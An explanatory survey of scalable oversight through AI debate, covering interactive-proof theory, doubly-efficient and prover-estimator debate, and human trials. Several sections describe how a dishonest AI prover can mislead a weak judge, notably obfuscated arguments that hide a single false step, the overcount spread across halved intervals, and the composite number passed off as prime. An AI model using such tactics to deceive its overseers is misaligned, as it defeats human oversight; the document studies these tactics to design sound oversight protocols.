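# Whether checkable AI reasoning can settle disputes about AI conclusions

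## What it would mean to settle a dispute by checking

AI systems now reach conclusions that the people who rely on them could not have reached alone. One proposal for settling disputes about these conclusions is to have the system supply reasoning in a form that a less capable person or program can check. This proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot fully evaluate.

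*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI submits a large, complicated pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). A second AI reviews it and objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends its code by tracing the function on that input, step by step. The reviewer claims that one step calls a library (ready-made code that the program borrows) that does not behave as the trace assumes. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version from the one documented. A person can then look up which version the machines run, without having read or understood the rest of the pull request.

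If the look-up shows that the reviewer is right about the version, the defence of the code has failed at a known point, but if the reviewer is wrong, only that objection has failed and the code may still contain other faults. To accept the whole pull request on that basis, the person also has to believe that the reviewer could find the most serious fault and had a reason to raise it. Much of the research on AI debate is about when that belief is justified.

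The hope of settling disputes by checking is old. Leibniz wanted a symbolic language so exact that disputants would take up their pens and say "Let us calculate!", as Couturat (2012) recounts in *The Logic of Leibniz*.

The modern vocabulary comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful party makes a claim and a weaker one questions it. Here, the prover is the AI system that makes the disputed claim and gives reasoning for it, and the judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept the claim. A checking procedure has completeness if the judge accepts a true claim whenever the prover argues for it honestly. It has soundness if the judge rejects a false claim however the prover argues for it. Either property is easy to get alone, since a judge can reject every claim to get soundness or accept every claim to get completeness. It is hard to get both, with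 small chances of error, in the time the judge has.

A rejected claim may still be true. In the procedure that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the judge rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, or if the allotted rounds of questions run out before the prover has made its case.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

A weak judge is useful only if checking a conclusion is easier than reaching it. Satisfiability problems show how large that gap can be. Each problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values for the variables that meet every condition or to show that no such values exist.

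The mathematician Ronald Graham made a problem famous by offering $100 for an answer. The problem is to divide the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, meaning three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. One variable per number records its group, and each triple adds two conditions, that its members are not all in the first group and not all in the second. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found a division that works for the numbers up to 7824. Nobody could have found it by trying all $2^{7824}$ possible divisions, a number with more than 2,300 digits. To check it, a computer only has to confirm that each of the 9,465 triples in the range has members in both groups. This takes a second, and whoever runs the check doesn't need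 to know how the search worked.

Complexity theorists call such a piece of evidence a certificate. Raising the limit by one, to 7825, adds seven new triples, and then no division works. There is no obvious certificate to give the judge for this claim. A million failed attempts would not prove it, because the claim is about every possible division. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million parts, and those into billions of smaller ones, and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. Their program also wrote a proof of almost 200 terabytes in a format that another program can check line by line. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), verifying the proof took about four years of processor time, after which Graham accepted the result and paid the prize.

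So the claim that no solution exists was checkable too, though only by machine and with a great deal of computation. It is not known whether every claim of this kind has a short certificate, and most complexity theorists expect that some do not. The pull request has a similar asymmetry. An input on which the program fails is a certificate that it has a bug, and anyone can check it by running the program, whereas the claim that there is no bug covers every input.

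The other half of the contrast, that finding a solution is hard, needs qualifying after the autumn of 2026. Many results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time to solve satisfiability problems grows exponentially (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it; Anthropic's appeared as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Little has changed in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (a clause is a single condition), and no computer could store an input that large. The P versus NP question is whether there is a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.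 It was still open on 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said he was 96 per cent confident that no such method exists.

### What the parties disagree about

People who argue over an AI system's conclusion may disagree about whether it is true, whether the argument offered supports it, or how the system actually reached it. These questions are easy to confuse, and checking helps much more with some than with others.

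A bad argument for a claim leaves open whether the claim is true. Suppose the production machines do run a different version of the library. The appeal to the documentation then fails, but the function may still return the right value, because the two versions may behave identically on that input.

A valid proof settles a dispute about its conclusion. Each step follows from the premises or from earlier steps by a rule that never leads from truths to a falsehood, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. This holds whoever or whatever wrote the proof, even if the model guessed the answer, found it by brute search or remembered it from its training data, and only then constructed the proof. The proof does not have to record the model's thinking, just as the division of the numbers up to 7824 does not have to record the search that produced it.

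A reader can have excellent grounds for believing a result and little idea why it is true. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's satisfiability algorithm, and the result has a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The page that presents it is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Heule and colleagues wrote that the proofs satisfiability programs produce are, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". The reader still needs to know that the machine checked the right statement. Szeider examined this separately for OpenAI's algorithm and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time.

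In what Zhang and colleagues call "verifiability without transparency," the judge can decide whether to accept a claim without seeing the model's internal state or reconstructing how it produced the answer. They want the judge to rely on checks of content because a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is poor evidence of how it actually did. The explanation can be plausible but inaccurate, and written reasoning can leave out factors that biased the result.

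How a model reached its conclusion doesn't matter when the conclusion has a mathematical proof, but it matters a great deal when no proof covers it. If a model recommends one job applicant over another, every reason it lists may be true, and the recommendation may still have come from something else, such as the applicant's name. An employer who verifies the listed reasons learns about the applicant, but not whether the model treats applicants fairly. Finding out whether the model took a shortcut or would answer differently for someone else requires evidence about the model, and checking its claims one at a time is a slow and indirect way to get it.

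Even when a dispute is only about whether a claim is true, the way a prover establishes the truth can have other effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes honesty, which is a guarantee about the claim being assessed, from the safety of the whole interaction. The framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it, so a judge may reach the right verdict on the claim but come away with a slanted view of something else.

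### Ways of checking and kinds of evidence

The simplest way to check is reading alone, in which the judge studies the prover's argument unaided and accepts it if it holds up. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge. Recursive checking splits a claim into subclaims, picks a disputed one, and repeats until what remains is small enough for the judge to decide directly, as happened with the library version. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

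A scheduling example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates what a second AI system adds. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, and can compare any one requirement for a speaker or a room with fixed records. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule violates exactly one. A single random check finds the violation with probability 1/200, and the organiser must check 190 requirements to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If a rival system has found the conflict, it can point to it, and the organiser needs to make only one comparison. This works only if the rival can find the conflict. The organiser must also read two records correctly, which is easy here, though the equivalent step is harder in most real disputes.

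OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the idea of training AI systems to argue in this way. In one example, a person asks for the best place to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the person can judge correctly and that neither system expects to change the person's mind about. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no theoretical guarantee that trained debaters would arrive at correct statements, and that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, through bias or lack of ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead proposes a cooperative procedure for reducing a complex disagreement to a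 simpler point that a weak judge can verify.

Theorems can address some of these doubts. Complexity theory defines exactly what it means for a limited judge to verify work it could not do itself, and a theorem can cover every strategy a dishonest prover might try, including ones nobody has thought of. But the theorems simplify human judgement to an oracle, a device that answers one small question whenever the procedure consults it, and they cannot establish that real people answer as reliably. Guarantees also differ in strength. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the guarantee Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for their form of debate holds only on average over questions.

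Only experiments can show how actual judges behave. Experiments with human judges measure this directly, but they are slow and expensive, and they require questions with known answers. Using a weaker model as the judge makes large experiments affordable, but the model may be a bad substitute for a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries helped people, while the effect on model judges ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy. A prover rewarded for convincing a judge may also learn to write clearer arguments or to exploit the judge's mistakes, and only experiments that train the prover can detect either change.

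Real disputes are messier evidence than any of these, because nobody controls the conditions and the cases that attract attention are not typical. But they do show what people keep arguing about after a check has succeeded. A check can give a judge sufficient reason to accept a claim without ending the dispute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that AI proofs of major theorems now routinely come with Lean certification, which establishes their correctness well beyond what a journal would normally require. He expects many people to deny the results anyway, for instance by pointing to unused Lean code or to small differences between the Lean version and the prose.

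## Theory: which questions a weak judge can settle

The theorems about debate apply to a game with exact rules, not to argument in general. In OpenAI's 2018 proposal, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks one system as the winner, and the other loses. Neither system has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, and both may give the same answer. Irving and his coauthors hoped that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but left this for experiments to test.

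### Debate between perfect players

How much could a judge learn from players who never make a mistake? To get an exact answer, the proposal replaces the person with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The program reads the question $q$ and the moves, and outputs 1 if the first player wins and 0 if the second does. With one move each, the first player can force a win exactly when

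$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

or in words, when there is a move $x$ such that for every reply $y$ the judge rules for the first player. The choice between Alaska and Bali has this form. If the judge can rank any two destinations, the first player wins only by naming a place that no reply can beat, so a single exchange between perfect players finds the best destination in the world.

More moves add more layers, as in "there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move such that for every reply," and so on. Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by how many layers each one needs.

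| Class | Questions in it | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time | Nothing: the judge works alone |
| NP | A "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | One prover, who supplies the certificate |
| $\Sigma_2$P | "There is an $x$ such that for every $y$ ...", with a polynomial-time check at the end | One move and one reply |
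| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | A debate whose number of moves grows polynomially with the question |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long, with a check that may take exponential time | A debate with cross-examination, explained below |

PSPACE is a very large class of problems. It includes determining who wins a board game with a limited number of turns, and predicting the outcome of a physical simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, provided each moment has a short description. The idea of alternating players predates AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces it to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, and notes that cryptographers later used competing provers to check outsourced computations.

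The Pythagorean triples problem shows how a second player can help the judge. It took an enormous machine proof to establish that the numbers from 1 to 7825 can't be divided into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, but a debate over that claim takes only one reply. A player who disputes the claim writes down a division, and the judge checks it. If a perfect player can't produce one that works, none exists. An ordinary player's failure to do so is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how thoroughly that player searched.

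### Halving a long computation

Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE because it uses a method for shrinking disagreements. Suppose two parties agree on a program and its input but dispute the output of its 1,048,576-step computation. A judge working through one step per second would need about 12 days to repeat the run.

Instead, the prover states what was in the computer's memory halfway through, after step 524,288. If the challenger accepts this state, the disagreement must have arisen in the second half; otherwise, it must have arisen in the first. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long, starts from a state both parties accept, and ends in a state they disagree about. The prover then states what was in memory at the midpoint of that stretch, and they repeat the process.

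Suppose the prover's account first goes wrong at step 700,000. The parties agree about step 524,288, disagree about step 786,432, agree about step 655,360, and so on. Since $1{,}048{,}576 = 2^{20}$, only one step is left after 20 rounds. The parties agree on the state after step 699,999 but dispute the state after step 700,000, so the judge runs that step and sees who is right. A prover whose account is correct throughout can't lose, because every step the challenger might end on is correct. If the prover's final state is false, a careful challenger will win, because a run that begins correctly and ends wrongly must contain a wrong step.

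Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. A memory of $S$ bits can be in at most $2^S$ different states, so a program that uses $S$ bits and doesn't loop forever stops within about $2^S$ steps. About $S$ halvings narrow the dispute to a single step, so the length of the debate is limited by how much memory the computation needs rather than how long it runs. Debates of this kind can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a machine with modest memory can determine who wins any of them by trying the lines of play one at a time and erasing each before it starts the next.

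Halving also works on claims that aren't naturally described as a series of steps. OpenAI's example is counting the primes below a very large number $x$. The prover states the count up to $x$ and the count up to $x/2$, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the challenger picks that half. Repeating this narrows the dispute to whether one particular number is prime. The judge does some addition and subtraction at each step, then tests that number.

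All this depends on the parties sharing a fixed procedure. If a step involves a coin toss, or a person who might answer differently on another day, two honest parties can reach different states without either making an error. OpenAI notes that its halving method works only for deterministic simulations. The challenger must also know the true state at each midpoint to tell which half to pursue.

The prover also has to stand by each state it gives. If it could revise the midpoint after learning which half the challenger had chosen, it could always move the error to the other half. A small experiment in the 2018 proposal measured the effect of commitment. The judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Two players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the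 other against it. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when any wrong digit counted as a win for the opponent.

### Splitting questions without an opponent

Two other proposals from 2018 also break hard questions into easier ones, but neither has anyone to point out the disputed part. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, a person divides a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in a single step. In the next round, the person can answer harder questions with copies of the improved model.

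Recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, applies the same idea to evaluation. Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict how much they would like an output. This breaks down when people can't rate the output. Leike and colleagues imagine a system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so the person rating the drafts gets help from other systems that summarise the plot, check the grammar or follow a character's development. Each job is easier than writing the novel, and people can train each helper with its own reward model, using further helpers if necessary.

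*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the ideal judgement in a way that fits both amplification and debate. It is a tree of questions, with people answering the small ones at the tips, and the tree is too large to work through in full. If each question splits into ten and this happens six times, there are a million tips. Debate follows one path of six choices and relies on an opponent to choose it well. Amplification trains a model to predict the answer at the top, and relies on the answers at every level below being good enough. According to Irving, both can in principle solve any problem in PSPACE if the human is a polynomial-time algorithm. But in amplification a wrong subanswer passes upwards unless the person combining the answers happens to notice it, whereas in debate the other side has an incentive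 to find it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to work out its next move, so honesty could be a winning strategy that no real AI system can carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this problem for a more limited set of questions. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

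Their model also includes human judgement. The argument is a procedure in which most steps are mechanical, but some are small questions for the human-judgement oracle, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. A real person answers the judge's questions, while the debaters predict what a person would say. The theorem counts only the judge's questions because only those take human time.

The simplest version uses cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup*, their 2020 report on debate research. Either debater, or the judge, may question a fresh copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages. A copy that doesn't know what the others have said can't adjust its answers to match theirs, so to escape detection, a lie has to agree with whatever the debater would say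 elsewhere. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

In the doubly-efficient version, the prover writes out the entire computation, the rival names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the computation of 1,048,576 steps, one objection replaces 20 rounds of halving. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

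Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. In a computation of 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the prover writes down the output of every gate and the rival gives the number of a faulty one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate it is, and three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. They conclude that for an input of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is somewhat optimistic, because the theorem's bound is a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input's length, and the multiple depends on the problem. If the judge's own program needs $n^3$ gates for an input of $n$ bits, their formula gives about 63 queries for a million bits. That is still very few, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited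 computing power, and the paper leaves open whether it holds for debaters with limited power.

People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended their result to an oracle that answers with some probability. In their example, a system follows a written plan to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The system excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If the rival objects, the question goes to human raters, and the system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

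The number of human judgements the judge needs in this version is proportional to $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in judgement. If every probability in the oracle moves by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer moves by less than $K\delta$. For a fixed $K$, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. The protocol as printed, with $K=1$, needs about 20 million samples of the disputed step. This figure is not a forecast, because constants in such proofs are usually loose and a version that the researchers formalised in Lean has different ones. The honest side is also only guaranteed to win a single debate with probability at least 3/5, though a majority vote over about 130 repetitions brings the chance of a wrong verdict down to one per cent.

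Sensitivity can eliminate the savings in human effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and hope that a person could oversee the drafting of a whole contract by reading a few sentences. This works if people's judgements are fixed, because the rival can point to the comma. But suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, all of which must pass, and the probability that a person approves each one falls from 100 to 99.9 per cent. The chance that every clause passes then falls to 37 per cent. $K$ is therefore above 600 and $K^2$ is around 400,000, so it would be quicker to read the whole contract.

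The more demanding requirement in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem is a written argument that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end. The prover may propose its own solution and even its own plan for checking it, but it must write out every step. The theorem does not cover a system that reaches a correct answer through a computation with no readable transcript of manageable length. Relaxing the requirement allows obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can feasibly find.

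### One prover instead of two

Debate needs two systems of comparable ability and a reason for at least one of them to tell the truth. A purely mathematical dispute doesn't need the second system. Adi Shamir published a theorem in 1992 showing that a single prover, by answering a series of randomised questions, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, and that the judge will almost always reject a false claim.

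This doesn't carry over to human judgement because the proof relies on arithmetic. The judge turns the logic of the computation into a formula, so that "A and B" becomes the product $AB$, and then evaluates it at random numbers other than 0 and 1. A lie that is consistent at 0 and 1 will almost certainly show up elsewhere. But asking a person whether a clause is clear makes no sense when the clause has the value 17. Shamir's theorem can fail if the computation consults an oracle. Debate still works, because the rival's objection leads to an ordinary question that a person can answer. Theorists say that a result relativises if it still holds when any oracle is added.

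Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two situations in which one prover is enough. The first is a robust computation, whose output stays the same if someone changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers. The prover commits to a list of all the answers people would have given. The judge then questions the prover to check that the list, if accurate, supports the conclusion. This step involves no human judgement, so the judge can use a form of the classical methods that requires reading only a few entries. Finally, the judge asks real people about those entries. A prover with a false conclusion must have falsified more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the list, so random checks will probably hit a false entry. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent, 90 random checks will all miss the false entries less than one time in a hundred.

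When later questions depend on earlier answers, a prover could choose among several nearly correct lists as the questioning goes on. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send checksums (short numerical summaries) of its answers at the start, much as halving requires it to commit to its midpoints. For robust computations, in the version that needs the fewest questions, the number people must answer grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, but the guarantee holds only against a cheating prover that runs in polynomial time. Other versions resist a prover with unlimited computing power but need more questions.

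In the second situation, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Its values at different points constrain one another, and one query is enough. A database can be converted into this form, so the method could apply to disputes about what a large fixed collection of records implies. There is no particular reason to think that a person's judgements follow a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

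Some condition like this is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. The conference schedule with one conflict among 200 requirements and the contract with one bad comma are both examples. A rival who knows where the conflict is can save the organiser 199 comparisons, which questioning the schedule's author can't do, however clever the questions.

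Chen and colleagues defend the robustness assumption by arguing that people make mistakes anyway, so a conclusion that flips when a few judgements change isn't worth much. They also argue that one can often add redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people. This seems right for a literature review but wrong for software security, where a single overlooked fault is enough to make a system insecure.

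### Is checking easier than producing?

All of these results rely on conclusions being easier to check than to reach. The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that this is true as generally as people assume. He argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

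Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies this to everyday purchases. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it was bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the discussion below the post, he says he can't write down a test for whether a fridge is the best one for his long-term values. He couldn't check a purported proof of it either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Outsourcing code raises a similar problem, since stating exactly what he wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program. He expects the same trouble when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, and thinks that delegating recursively, as in amplification, makes it worse.

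Commenters replied that Wentworth had changed the claim, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A buyer may miss many of a fridge's faults and still find comparing fridges far less work than building one. Another commenter pointed out that choosing a fridge isn't a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody has stated it precisely enough. Wentworth answered that for AI risk he doesn't need most properties to be hard to check. A single property is enough to block delegation if a system must have it for people to survive and people can't check for it.

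Debate offers a further reply, since the judge doesn't have to find the fault. A security hole in a large program may be very hard to discover, but like any other bug it is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it. So the relevant comparison is between how hard it is to make a false claim look good and how hard it is for a capable opponent to expose it. This is a good answer to the code example, at least where the opponent is strong, but it does little for the fridge example. Every theorem here starts from a procedure that would give the right answer if people had the patience to carry it out, and Wentworth's complaint is that for some important questions nobody has such a procedure. Theorems about checking can't supply one. He still gives a significant probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work, though he doesn't expect the approach to work as a rule.

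### Advantages that come from learning

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an AI system's advantage over its judge is computational. They think it unlikely that any physical computer, including one running an AI system, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone those of PSPACE. The new satisfiability algorithms of 2026 do little to weaken this argument, since they bring no speed-up at any feasible problem size. When a system appears to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, Lechner and colleagues say it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

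They also point out that a winning strategy can exist without a system being able to find it. The standard theorems assume that both debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only a range of possible judges and have to learn from verdicts, one question at a time, without ever seeing the true answers. They construct cases in which debaters who compete never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This weakens the argument for training systems by debate more than the argument for using debate on a particular dispute, because the standard theorems still apply if the two systems already know what the judge will accept.

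The point about learned knowledge affects both uses. The theory answers part of it, because the oracle in doubly-efficient debate can stand for a search result or a sensor reading as well as a person's opinion. If a system's advantage is that it has read a paper the judge hasn't, it can cite the paper and the judge can look. But if a model has learned a regularity from very many examples, there may be no single record to cite and no sequence of small steps that leads to the prediction. OpenAI's 2018 proposal includes a simple version of this limit, which is that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The equivalent of seeing the coin for a protein is measuring its structure in a laboratory.

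## Theory: arguments with flaws that no one can find

The halving method settles a dispute over a long computation only if the challenger can tell which half contains the error. This proved to be a serious restriction in 2019, when OpenAI ran trials of debate with people in place of the AI systems. A debater could be fairly sure that an argument was wrong but have no idea where the error was.

### Trials with human debaters

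Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. For each question, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Each round narrowed the debate to a single disputed claim, and the last claim decided the winner. If a debater couldn't show a flaw in the opponent's argument, the judge was to assume that the argument had none.

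That assumption failed in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but debate is meant to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other.

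Barnes and colleagues also worked out how a debater could exploit this deliberately. Suppose the debaters dispute a count, such as the number of primes below some large number, and can count exactly over short intervals but must estimate over long ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and, each time the intervals are halved, divides the excess between the two halves. Halving ten times gives 1,024 short intervals, and only about eight of their stated counts are wrong. An honest opponent who knows the true total but has to guess which half to pursue each time will probably end up at a correct count and lose.

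In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make what they called an obfuscated argument about every physics question they had been studying. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can find the few flawed steps among the many sound ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

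Their recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the debater chooses a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if $A$ is true, the first if $A$ is false), and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion by splitting it in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

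Long arguments with many indispensable steps are hard to ban because honest debaters sometimes need them. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the claims in one honest physics argument and already had around 30. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Someone attacking a true argument of this kind can also make the same objection as an honest critic of an obfuscated one, that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge is unlikely to tell the two arguments apart by checking a few steps, because those steps will almost certainly all be correct even in the obfuscated one.

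A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion might rest on a feeling, acquired by solving many physics problems, that a certain approach will get messy. Such a feeling is hard to defend step by step. She also said that her team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that no expert could find them comes mainly from the team's own attempts.

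### A composite number passed off as a prime

A cleaner example comes from number theory, where one can prove that a number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding any of those factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if $N$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For $N = 91$ the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

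Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dishonest prover can use this gap. Suppose that $N$ is the product of two unknown primes of about 300 digits each, and the prover claims that $N$ is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the prover divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into 100 ranges and makes 100 claims of the form "$N$ has no factor in this range". Exactly one claim is false, because $N$ has only one factor between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$. The prover chooses the ranges so that, as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to contain that factor.

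Both sides can run the Miller–Rabin test and see that $N$ is composite, but neither can tell which range is false. Anyone who could reliably identify it could split that range into 100 smaller ones, choose again, and find the factor after about 150 rounds.

In ordinary recursive debate the challenger must pick a range anyway. It has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of also picking the right smaller range inside it. Eventually only one number is left, and the judge can divide $N$ by it. The division almost certainly leaves a remainder, so the prover wins with a false claim.

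Barnes and Christiano's version of this example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. They don't think the example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind a primality test. Failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence, while failing to find a hole in the proof is strong evidence. They are more worried about arguments that a judge can't recognise as suspicious in this way.

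### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by relieving the second system of the job of finding the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, it only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has the following steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with it.
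2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure, the prover gains the difference if it correctly said whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses it otherwise.
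5. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the debate continues with that one.
6. When a claim is small enough, the judge decides it. The prover again gains or loses the difference between the truth and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the example, the estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives a probability of 0 that $N$ is prime. The prover presents its 100 ranges. The estimator assigns a probability of 0.99 to each claim that a range has no factor, and adds that exactly one of the claims is false. Without this addition, if the claims were independent, they would all be true with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. That would contradict the estimator's earlier estimate of 0, and the prover could gain from the difference.

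The prover now has to pick a range. Suppose for simplicity that the judge could check a whole range at once. If the prover says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 when the range has no factor and loses 0.99 when it does. Its average gain is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

If the prover says that 0.99 is too high, the signs change and the average is still 0. Splitting the range again doesn't help, since the estimator can give each of the 100 smaller ranges a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the factor. The prover has also given up the reward it would have earned in the first step by admitting that $N$ is composite. It therefore gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

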